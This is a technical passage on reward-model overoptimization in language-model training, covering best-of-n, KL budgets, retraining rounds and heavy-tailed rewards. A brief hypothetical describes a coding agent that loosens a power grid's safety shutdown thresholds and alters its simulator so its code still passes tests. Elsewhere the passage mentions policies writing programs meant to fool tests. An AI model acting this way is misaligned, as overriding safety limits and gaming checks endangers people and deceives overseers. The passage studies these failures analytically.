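Both formulas have exactly one peak, but other overoptimization curves may not. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, under best-of-n, the average gold reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Under this theorem, the curve can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

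The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles by proxy reward, 1 for the top 0.1%, and 0 for everything else. Best-of-3 has an average gold reward of 0.61, best-of-45 has 0.05 and best-of-1,000 has 0.63, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n when the gold reward, plotted against the proxy reward, changes direction at most once. This is plausible for a fault like excessive length. But a developer who doesn't know how the gold reward varies with the proxy reward can't check this condition, so after seeing the gold reward fall, they can't be certain that it will keep falling.

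### Retraining the reward model along the way

Developers often collect new human comparisons partway through, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this is worth. Split a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, and assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Then the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

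Retraining thus adds β·d·log k to the gold reward but doesn't change the α term, including any loss from ordinary noise.

Taken literally, the formula puts the peak k times as far away and makes it k times as high, so four rounds would allow sixteen times the KL divergence and four times the gain. With enough rounds, the gain at a fixed distance would grow without limit, which the square-root law rules out. This happens because the curve has infinite slope at the origin, and every new round starts there again. Gao and colleagues expected the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, but they had no estimate of that number.

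Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment on a small scale, training a policy with 410 million parameters for four rounds using proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, and for most variants the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Every variant still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

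At a fixed distance, the formula also predicts that each round adds less than the one before, with the second, third and fourth rounds adding 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 times β·d. Wolf and colleagues didn't hold the distance fixed, so their results can't confirm these figures. However, their reward models became more accurate from round to round, which casts doubt on the assumption that the coefficients are constant.

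### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no simple rule. Aouad and colleagues looked for such a rule, trying to determine how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support.

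Their theory starts from a large set of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and must choose the pairs without knowing the rewards. The reference policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to reward, and the optimized policy can use the comparisons in any way. Its average gold reward then exceeds the reference policy's by at most

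σ · √( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The part with K is the square-root law again. The reference policy does not depend on the rewards, so the reward of the response it picks is normally distributed, and the earlier derivation applies.

The part with M has a short proof of its own.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
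2. The gain therefore can't exceed Z, the amount by which the best response that is both relevant and in the data beats the average. Z counts as zero if no such response is above average. On average, at most 2pM responses are both relevant and in the data.
3. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × lead) over those responses, where a response's lead is its reward minus the average. The average of exp(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).
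4. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the expression from the square-root law with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the set's complete ranking. The policy takes a random sample of about e^K relevant responses from the set and returns the best. It gains about σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), and the factor of √2 arises because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. With a large amount of data, the same result holds for noisy comparisons, in which the better response is only more likely to win.

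They advise setting the KL budget near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves potential gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The budget should grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so twice as many comparisons justify 0.69 more nats, or one bit, and ten times as many justify 2.3 more nats.

The absolute level is much less certain. The fraction p describes how far preference data carries over between prompts, and nobody has a way to measure it for a real model. Even if p were known, the theory would leave a wide gap. With p at 0.1 and M at 300,000, the upper limit stops rising at 11.0 nats, the constructed policy stops improving at about 4.4 nats, and the advice gives 10.3 nats.

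Gold reward also has no peak in the theory. In the construction, the proxy reward is the best estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so the two are equal in expectation and a larger budget never lowers expected gold reward. The gain rises with the square root of K and then levels off. With a worse proxy the gain could fall, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 public chatbot prompts, and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs without noise, and they trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. They repeated the experiment with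 exponential tilting, simulated by reweighting the same responses, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones.

They fitted the peak gold reward as a constant plus a multiple of a function of M, and compared four choices of that function. Some of the fits are listed below with their R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the function accounts for.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
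|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noise-free | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | noise-free | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 improves results steadily but slowly, and there is no sign that a large dataset lets developers optimize without limit.

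The evidence for √(log M) over plain log M is weaker. The two fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fits better by a small but statistically significant margin. The near-tie is unsurprising because √(log M) is almost linear in log M over this range of M. Halfway along the range of log M, it differs from a straight line between its endpoints by only about 4% of its total rise. The fits also include an additive constant that the theory lacks, which gives both functions more freedom to match the data.

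The rule about where to stop remains mostly untested, because the fits concern the peak's height rather than its position. Best-of-8,192 reaches only 8 nats, so if p were close to 1, it couldn't have found a peak at log 300,000, or 12.6 nats. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Its results may depend as much on the variety of prompts as on the number of comparisons. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the low tail was longer than the high one. They leave tests with human judges and with trained policies to future work.

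### Bits of selection and bits of information

A comparison between two responses has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit of information about the gold reward. Gao and colleagues trained each proxy in their main experiment on 90,000 comparisons, so the labels added at most 90,000 bits to what the proxy had learned in pretraining. Optimizing harder against the proxy doesn't change this limit, but the bits of selection increase with n.

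Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, focus on the information in the proxy, which they define as the mutual information between the gold and proxy reward functions. This is the number of bits of uncertainty about the gold reward that learning the proxy removes. The developer must supply at least that many bits to build the proxy. They ask how much information a proxy needs before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

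In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe, with gold reward 1, or unsafe, with gold reward 0. Say that one outcome in a thousand is safe, and that the designer wants the agent to end up in a safe one at least half the time. Compared with picking an outcome at random, this requires a KL divergence of at least

0.5·log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.999) = 3.98 bits.

In their model, though, the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy has to identify safe outcomes in a million different situations, which takes about 4 million bits of information. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards between −1 and 1, in which the required information is also a KL divergence divided by the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

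So the same task takes about 4 bits of selection and 4 million bits of information. Aouad and colleagues' limit has a similar structure. It is negligible until M is comparable to 1/p, where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a prompt. Beyond that, it allows one more useful bit of selection each time the number of comparisons doubles. A developer can therefore add bits of selection far more easily than the information needed to make them useful.

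The two theories differ on what happens when the proxy carries too little information for the amount of selection applied. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a worthless proxy does no damage, because it leads to a response of average quality, like those of the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues assume that the starting point is much better than a typical attainable outcome. In their example, a coding agent manages a power grid that would keep running under human control if the agent did nothing. An agent that works hard to reduce recorded outages may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. In this case, strong optimization of a poor proxy takes the gold reward below its starting level, as in the falling part of an overoptimization curve.

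The result assumes that outcomes have independent rewards, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Real reward models generalize, and one that could judge whole classes of outcomes at once would need much less information. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, where the requirement depends on the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance may be no larger than that of reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. Their argument is plausible for some environments, but they offer no measurements, and the information requirement depends almost entirely on whether it holds.

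They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns a policy that maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from the best uninformed starting policies, where λ is what they call optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy containing no more than that many bits, and a positive λ, for which the policy does better than its starting point. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give a safe upper limit for λ.

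## Whether equal KL means equal pressure for different optimizers

Researchers often plot several optimizers on one KL axis and compare them at the same value. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defends such comparisons between best-of-n sampling and PPO on the ground that one can measure the KL divergence of either from the same policy. To conclude from such a plot that one optimizer is more prone to overoptimization than another, a reader needs three premises:

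1. KL divergence measures how far a policy has changed from the reference policy.
2. How far the policy has changed measures how hard the optimizer has pushed on the proxy reward.
3. Equal pressure on the same proxy reward produces equal overoptimization.

The premise that KL divergence measures change is more secure than the other two, because it is true by definition and only measurement errors can undermine it. The usual formula for best-of-n can overstate its KL divergence, and a sampled estimate for reinforcement learning can be too low because it misses rare responses.

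### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same improvement in gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall only at a far higher divergence. PPO could therefore still be improving at a KL divergence where best-of-n had already passed its peak. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the likely errors overstate best-of-n's divergence and understate PPO's, making the gap look smaller than it is.

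Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods search. Best-of-n samples only from the initial policy, whereas each PPO update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

Best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. PPO still had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on, so it needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends for any one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

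OpenAI's 2022 post on best-of-n had already warned that "not all nats are equal". It described best-of-n as a brute-force method that achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning when the KL budget is small. In the WebGPT project, a best-of-64 model, at most 3.2 nats from its reference, outperformed the reinforcement learning model. This may be partly because best-of-64 could browse many more websites.

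The comparison may have been unfair to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues' main PPO runs had no KL penalty. A penalized policy might have reached a higher gold reward at the same KL.

Their separate runs with a penalty partly address this objection. The penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold reward there, so it only widened the gap between the two. A penalized run levelled off at some KL divergence, with about the same gold reward as an unpenalized run passing through that point, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping. Their evidence is that the gold curves overlap on a plot, and they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

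In a more recent comparison, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used penalized reinforcement learning throughout. They tested PPO, GRPO and best-of-n on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a 7-billion-parameter one. They searched widely for good PPO and GRPO settings and kept the best run of each. For best-of-n, they used up to 10,000 samples and calculated the KL divergence with Beirami and colleagues' estimator. They also estimated the highest reward that any policy could reach at each KL divergence.

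Best-of-n came close to that limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of its gain. So the gap that Gao and colleagues found can't be due only to their missing penalty. Longer training might narrow it, though, since Ziegler and colleagues had found that training longer closed most of a similar gap. Aminian and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which best-of-n had a high win rate at a given KL divergence, often higher than that of penalized reinforcement learning.

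This 2026 comparison uses only proxy rewards, so it can't show which method overoptimizes more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat KL divergence as a rough guide to how much of the original model's general ability survives training. If they are right, it makes sense to compare optimizers at equal KL divergence to see which one gains more reward for about the same loss of general ability. The comparison doesn't show which one has put more optimization pressure on the proxy.

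### Separating changes in score from changes at the same score

The chain rule for KL divergence, a standard identity, helps explain how two optimizers of a proxy reward can use the same number of nats so differently. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) gives a short proof.

1. Group the responses by proxy reward. Write p(r) for the probability that the optimized policy's response scores r, and p₀(r) for the same probability under the reference policy.
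2. A response y that scores r then has probability p(r) · π(y | r), where π(y | r) is the share of y among the policy's responses with that score.
3. The log-ratio of the response is therefore log( p(r) / p₀(r) ) + log( π(y | r) / π₀(y | r) ).
4. Averaging over the optimized policy's responses gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(p ‖ p₀) + E[ KL( π(· | r) ‖ π₀(· | r) ) ].

The reward part, KL(p ‖ p₀), measures how far the distribution of proxy rewards has moved. The other term, the same-score part, measures how far the policy has shifted probability among responses that the proxy scores equally.

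The same-score part of the KL is zero for best-of-n. Best-of-n chooses by score alone and breaks ties at random, so responses with the same score keep their relative frequencies. The same is true of threshold selection, exponential tilting and soft best-of-n. All four methods multiply each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on its score.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. An update tends to make every feature of a high-scoring response more likely, including features unrelated to the score, and the change spreads to other responses because they share the network's parameters. A policy can also lose variety. If 1,000 responses are equally likely under the reference policy and all have the top score, a policy that always produces one of them has a same-score part of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but no higher proxy reward than a policy that uses all of them.

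When the proxy is a pass-or-fail check, KL divergence splits into three terms, for changes in the pass rate, in the distribution of passing responses and in the distribution of failing ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives this split for the reversed divergence. In the conventional direction, the last two terms are weighted by the optimized policy's pass and fail rates.

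Suppose the reference policy writes programs that pass their tests 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. The change in pass rate contributes 1.76 nats of KL. If the policy has also settled on one of 50 equally likely passing programs, that adds 0.9 · log 50, or 3.52 nats. Two thirds of the total 5.28 nats then comes from settling on one program, which doesn't change the pass rate.

### What log 2 nats can achieve

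In a minimal example, every response is either long or short and either accurate or inaccurate. The reference policy produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. The proxy reward is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, regardless of accuracy. The gold reward gives 1 point for a long response and 2 for an accurate one. Gold rewards in the table are relative to the reference policy's average.

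| Policy | Reward part (nats) | Same-score part (nats) | Total KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always long | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Always accurate | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Always inaccurate | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always long and accurate | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Always long and inaccurate | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1 | −0.5 |

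A KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, is enough to raise the proxy reward from average to its maximum, but a policy can also diverge by the same amount by changing only its accuracy, which leaves the proxy reward unchanged. So KL divergence doesn't measure the pressure on the proxy. Best-of-n approaches the "always long" policy as n grows, and its divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which the policy that has changed more exploits the proxy less. Three outputs start out equally likely and all are worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a reward of 1. A policy that moves most of its probability to one of the other outputs has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats, and its proxy reward falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that moves slightly towards the overrated output has a divergence of only 0.013 nats, and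 its proxy reward rises to 0.40. The example is valid but a little artificial, since a properly working optimizer would not lower the score it is meant to raise. The "always inaccurate" policy is a more realistic concern, because optimizing the proxy reward does not discourage changes that leave it the same.

### When scores never tie

The chain rule needs care with real reward models, because a neural network rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score. If all the scores differ, each score identifies a single response, and the same-score part is zero for every policy. Irrelevant changes then appear in the reward part, as sudden jumps in probability between responses whose scores are almost identical.

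One remedy is to group scores into narrow bands and apply the chain rule to the bands. Exponential tilting then has a small same-score part, because it still favours higher scores within a band. This part is at most about 0.02 nats if the bands are narrow enough that tilting changes the odds between any two responses in a band by a factor of at most 1.5.

The other remedy needs no bands. Take any policy π, and let π\* be the tilted policy with the same average proxy reward. Korbak and colleagues' identity, log(π/π₀) = log(π/π\*) + r/β − log Z, holds for every response. Averaged over π, it gives

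KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π ‖ π\*),

because r/β − log Z has the same average under both policies, and that average is KL(π\* ‖ π₀). This is the smallest divergence at which any policy can reach the given proxy reward, so call it the required KL. Whatever remains is surplus.

When proxy rewards are normally distributed, best-of-1,000 sampling raises the mean proxy reward by 3.24 standard deviations, with a KL of 5.91 nats. A tilted policy would need 5.25 nats for the same gain, so best-of-1,000 has a surplus of about 0.7 nats. A policy trained by reinforcement learning that gained two standard deviations at 20 nats would have a surplus of 18 nats, because a tilted policy would need only 2 nats for that gain.

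Monteiro Paes and colleagues' estimators can measure the required KL. They reweight samples from the reference policy to calculate the reward and KL divergence of the tilted policy at a range of penalty strengths. A developer can then look up the KL divergence at which the tilted policy matches a trained policy's proxy reward. The estimators need no gold reward or training, and their estimates of the reward gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt.

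(The paper also gives an exact formula for the best possible gain, which is the penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergence and its reverse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that this disproves the square-root law. But when rewards are normally distributed, both divergences are σ²/(2β²), so the formula gives a gain of σ²/β, which is exactly σ·√(2K).)

### Why surplus KL can do harm

Surplus nats can affect gold reward, so a developer can't just subtract them and compare optimizers by what is left. In the earlier table, the "always long and accurate" and "always long and inaccurate" policies have the same proxy reward and the same reward part, but their gold rewards differ by two points.

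The same thing happens with continuous rewards. Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy and gold rewards are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. Tilting the policy towards the proxy until the average proxy reward reaches 2 gives a KL divergence of 2 nats and, because the rewards are correlated, raises the average gold reward to 1.2. Another policy could have the same distribution of proxy rewards but leave the average gold reward at 0, by producing responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Its KL divergence is 3.125 nats, which is the same 2 nats plus a same-score part of 1.125. A third policy with the same proxy distribution and the same KL divergence of 3.125 nats could raise the average gold reward to 2.4.

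The square-root law limits this effect. If gold rewards among responses with equal proxy scores are sub-Gaussian with scale s, a same-score part of K₂ nats can move the average gold reward by at most s·√(2K₂) in either direction. In the example, s is 0.8 and the limit is 1.2, which both policies reach. With a same-score part of 10 nats, the limit would be 3.6 standard deviations, so a reinforcement learning run with a large surplus could do much worse or much better than best-of-n at the same proxy reward.

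The direction of the effect on gold reward depends on the optimizer, not on the number of nats. Changes that the proxy ignores could raise the gold reward as often as they lower it. But the reference policy has usually been trained to do the task fairly well, so most arbitrary changes to it are probably harmful. Gao and colleagues' results fit a mixture of helpful and harmful changes, since at equal proxy reward PPO had a lower gold reward than best-of-n early in training and a higher peak later. The chain rule shows how such differences can arise, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure the split, so we don't know how much each part contributed.

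### Optimizers that agree at equal KL

In several cases, KL divergence puts different optimizers on a common scale. Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gold reward grew with the number of comparisons in nearly the same way under best-of-n and exponential tilting. Across three proxy sizes, with and without label noise, the share of variation their formula explained differed by at most 0.01 between the two methods. They describe tilting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and treat the agreement as a sign that their law doesn't depend on the optimizer.

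The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods changed the probability of a response only according to its proxy reward. None of their KL divergence therefore came from changing the relative probabilities of responses with the same score. Reinforcement learning can change those probabilities, but the experiment didn't train a policy.

Wahi's paper gives an example with enough figures to compare methods at equal KL divergence, although Wahi doesn't make that comparison. Five outputs have reference probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their proxy rewards are 0, 0.45, 0.8, 0.92 and 1, and their gold rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the proxy gives its highest scores to two rare and poor outputs. Wahi compares best-of-n and tilting with a third method, which stands in for rewriting the prompt and can reweight the outputs in only one fixed direction and up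 to a fixed strength.

| Method | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-9 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Tilting, moderate | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Prompt stand-in, full strength | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-48 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Tilting, strong | 2.66 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Best-of-n and tilting agree closely near the peak and well past it. At the same KL divergence and proxy reward, the prompt stand-in has a lower gold reward because it puts 11% of its probability on the worst of the overrated outputs, compared with 4% for best-of-9. Every output in this example has a different score, so none of the methods has a same-score part, and the difference comes entirely from how they spread probability over the scores.

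Two trained optimizers can also give similar results at equal KL divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares its algorithm with PPO on summarization and on a dialogue dataset. Both algorithms penalize divergence from the same fine-tuned model, and the paper varies the strength of the penalty to get policies at different distances from that model. At equal KL divergence, the two reached very similar proxy rewards, and the remaining differences looked like noise. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' runs with different penalties, gold reward depended only on KL divergence.

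In these cases, the optimizers either choose by proxy score alone or adjust a network's parameters in similar ways, so any surplus is probably of similar size and kind. KL divergence is therefore a fair way to compare optimizers within such a family. Between families, a difference at equal KL may reflect different surpluses rather than different pressure.

Even within a family, comparing KL divergences requires the same proxy. In a second version of Wahi's example, the proxy overrates the most common output instead of the rare ones. The prompt stand-in then lowers the gold reward from 0.31 to 0.04 at a KL divergence of 0.44 nats. With the other proxy, it was still doing well at more than twice that divergence.

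KL divergence limits how much any optimizer can change the average gap between proxy and gold reward, but this limit doesn't measure optimization pressure. Wahi shows that if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, the gap can change by at most M·√(K/2) at a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy. With M = 0.5, a policy within 0.08 nats of the reference can't widen the gap by more than 0.1. The limit applies to trained networks, selected samples and rewritten prompts, but using it requires measuring the KL divergence.

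For prompts, developers usually limit the number of edits or the length of the text instead. Neither converts into nats, because one added line can change a model's behaviour far more than a long addition. Wahi reports that a prompt change in a production system raised the pass rate on one of a judge model's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

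### Proxy reward as the axis

Proxy reward may seem a better axis than KL divergence, since the curves of PPO and best-of-n look more alike when plotted against it. Gao and colleagues suggest it as a possible measure of optimization because the optimizer maximizes it directly. It also ignores changes that earn no proxy reward, which KL divergence wrongly counted in the two-bit example.

The resemblance arises because an optimizer with no same-score part has the same average gold reward, h(r), at each proxy score r as the reference policy. Its overall average gold reward is therefore the average of h over its scores. If h is a straight line, as in the model of proxy error with normal noise, the average proxy reward determines the average gold reward, and all such optimizers follow the same curve. If h is curved, the average gold reward also depends on the spread of scores, as it did for the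 prompt stand-in. Policies with a large same-score part can depart from the curve altogether.

Proxy reward has several defects as an axis.

- Its units are arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues had to shift and rescale each proxy's scores before they could compare them. Wahi raises the same problem for the gap between proxy and gold reward, and suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed since the start, which removes the arbitrary zero but not the arbitrary scale.
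- It can stop moving while the policy keeps changing. Once every program passes its tests, the proxy reward stays at its maximum even if the policy goes on to replace sound programs with ones written to fool the tests.
- It separates runs that KL divergence puts together. Gao and colleagues' penalized and unpenalized PPO runs had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence but different proxy rewards, so on a proxy axis a penalized run would look more heavily optimized for the same result.
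- Some methods have no proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left out direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of responses, because it uses no explicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues could still draw overoptimization curves for it by using KL divergence.

The required KL removes the problem of units, because it converts the proxy reward that a policy reached into nats and doesn't change if someone rescales the reward model or shifts its zero. PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average proxy reward on a prompt have the same required KL, whatever their total divergence. Since the required KL depends only on proxy reward, it keeps proxy reward's other defects.

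It is also hard to measure for heavily optimized policies. Estimating it means reweighting samples from the reference policy, and N samples can't represent a tilted policy more than log N nats away. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt, which reach at most 9.2 nats, and they report that their estimates converge more slowly as the penalty gets weaker. A policy whose typical proxy reward is higher than that of any sampled response can't be placed on this axis, although its KL divergence from the reference policy is still easy to estimate from its own responses.

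## Whether KL divergence hides rare, extreme exploitation

The square-root law limits how much reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence, but only if extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

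A reward r is heavy-tailed if P(r > x), the probability that it exceeds x, falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. This means that e^(sx) · P(r > x) grows without limit for every positive s. The lognormal distribution and power laws such as x⁻³ are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### Building the policy

The proof constructs the policy explicitly.

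1. Choose a constant c, the desired gain in average reward, and a much larger threshold t. Let p be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t.
2. Raise the total probability of these responses from p to c/t, multiplying each by the same factor, and scale all other responses down to make room.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share of about c/t now sits on rewards above t.
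4. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) · log(1/p). Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) eventually becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of t, so this bound shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ under the reference policy, for every t from 1 upwards. Its average is then 1.5. Now move 0.1% of the probability onto responses that score above 10,000, which the reference policy produces once in 10¹² draws. Those responses average 15,000, so they add 15 to the average, and the total is about 16.5. The cost is

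0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats.

Best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, about ten times as much, and raises the average only to 1.8. Raising the average to 16.5 with best-of-n would take about 1,800 samples, or 6.5 nats.

The exploiting responses become a billion times as likely as before. KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that factor, 20.7, and then multiplies it by the 0.1% of the time that the policy uses them. Higher thresholds make the same gain cheaper still:

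| Rewards above | Share of probability moved | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Chance that 1,000 samples include an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 16.3 | about 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 16.5 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 16.5 | 1% |

The last column raises a practical worry. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so a developer who only reads its outputs may not be able to tell the two apart.

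The construction for reward distributions also works for distributions over text. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two language models therefore equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. The reweighted distribution over whole responses determines the new model's next-token probabilities.

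With heavy tails, exponential tilting also fails because its normalizing constant is infinite, and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. The required KL, the smallest divergence needed to reach a given proxy reward, is zero for every reward, so an axis based on it would put every policy at zero.

### Why light tails restore the limit

The derivation of the square-root law started from an upper bound that holds for any reward. For every positive s, the gain at K nats is at most K/s plus (1/s) · log E₀[ exp( s(r − μ) ) ]. If the reward is light-tailed, the second term is finite for small enough s, so the gain is finite at any KL divergence. As K approaches zero, both terms vanish if s shrinks at a suitable rate. Kwa and colleagues prove the same result by showing that tilting gives the highest average reward for a given KL divergence.

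An exponentially distributed reward is about as close to heavy-tailed as a light-tailed reward can be. Multiplying its average by 11 takes 7.6 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.02 in the worked example. With 0.02 nats, its average rises by about a fifth.

Independent, light-tailed errors don't stop optimization from raising the gold reward. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, the tilting factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for gold and another for error. The policy's gold rewards are then distributed as if the tilt had used gold reward alone with the same β, and the error only adds nats of KL divergence. If both parts have tails light enough to allow tilting at any strength, and gold has no upper limit, the average gold reward grows without limit as β shrinks.

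### What happens to the gold reward

The construction needs a heavy-tailed proxy reward but does not directly constrain the gold reward. If the gold reward is light-tailed, the limit above caps how far it can rise, and the same argument with the sign reversed caps how far it can fall. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, a normally distributed gold reward can move by at most 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The proxy reward can then rise arbitrarily high while the gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

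So a small KL divergence protects a light-tailed gold reward even from a very bad proxy, but not a gold reward with a heavy lower tail, as an agent might have if its worst mistakes are extremely harmful. If the worked example is reversed, so that losses exceed t with probability t⁻³, a policy that causes a loss above 10,000 once in a thousand attempts has the same KL divergence of 0.02 nats, but its average gold reward is 15 points lower than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that in this case a heavy-tailed gold reward "could even go to minus infinity".

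### Counting bits doesn't avoid the problem

Threshold selection cannot make a response more than 1/π₀(S) times as likely, so it can't produce the policy in the worked example. But when the error is heavy-tailed, the average gold reward of the surviving responses can still return to its baseline as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues show this assuming that the error is independent of the gold reward and that some regularity conditions hold, mainly that gold has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

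Suppose that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, which exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1.

| Threshold on the proxy reward | Bits of selection | Average gold reward of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 0.03 |

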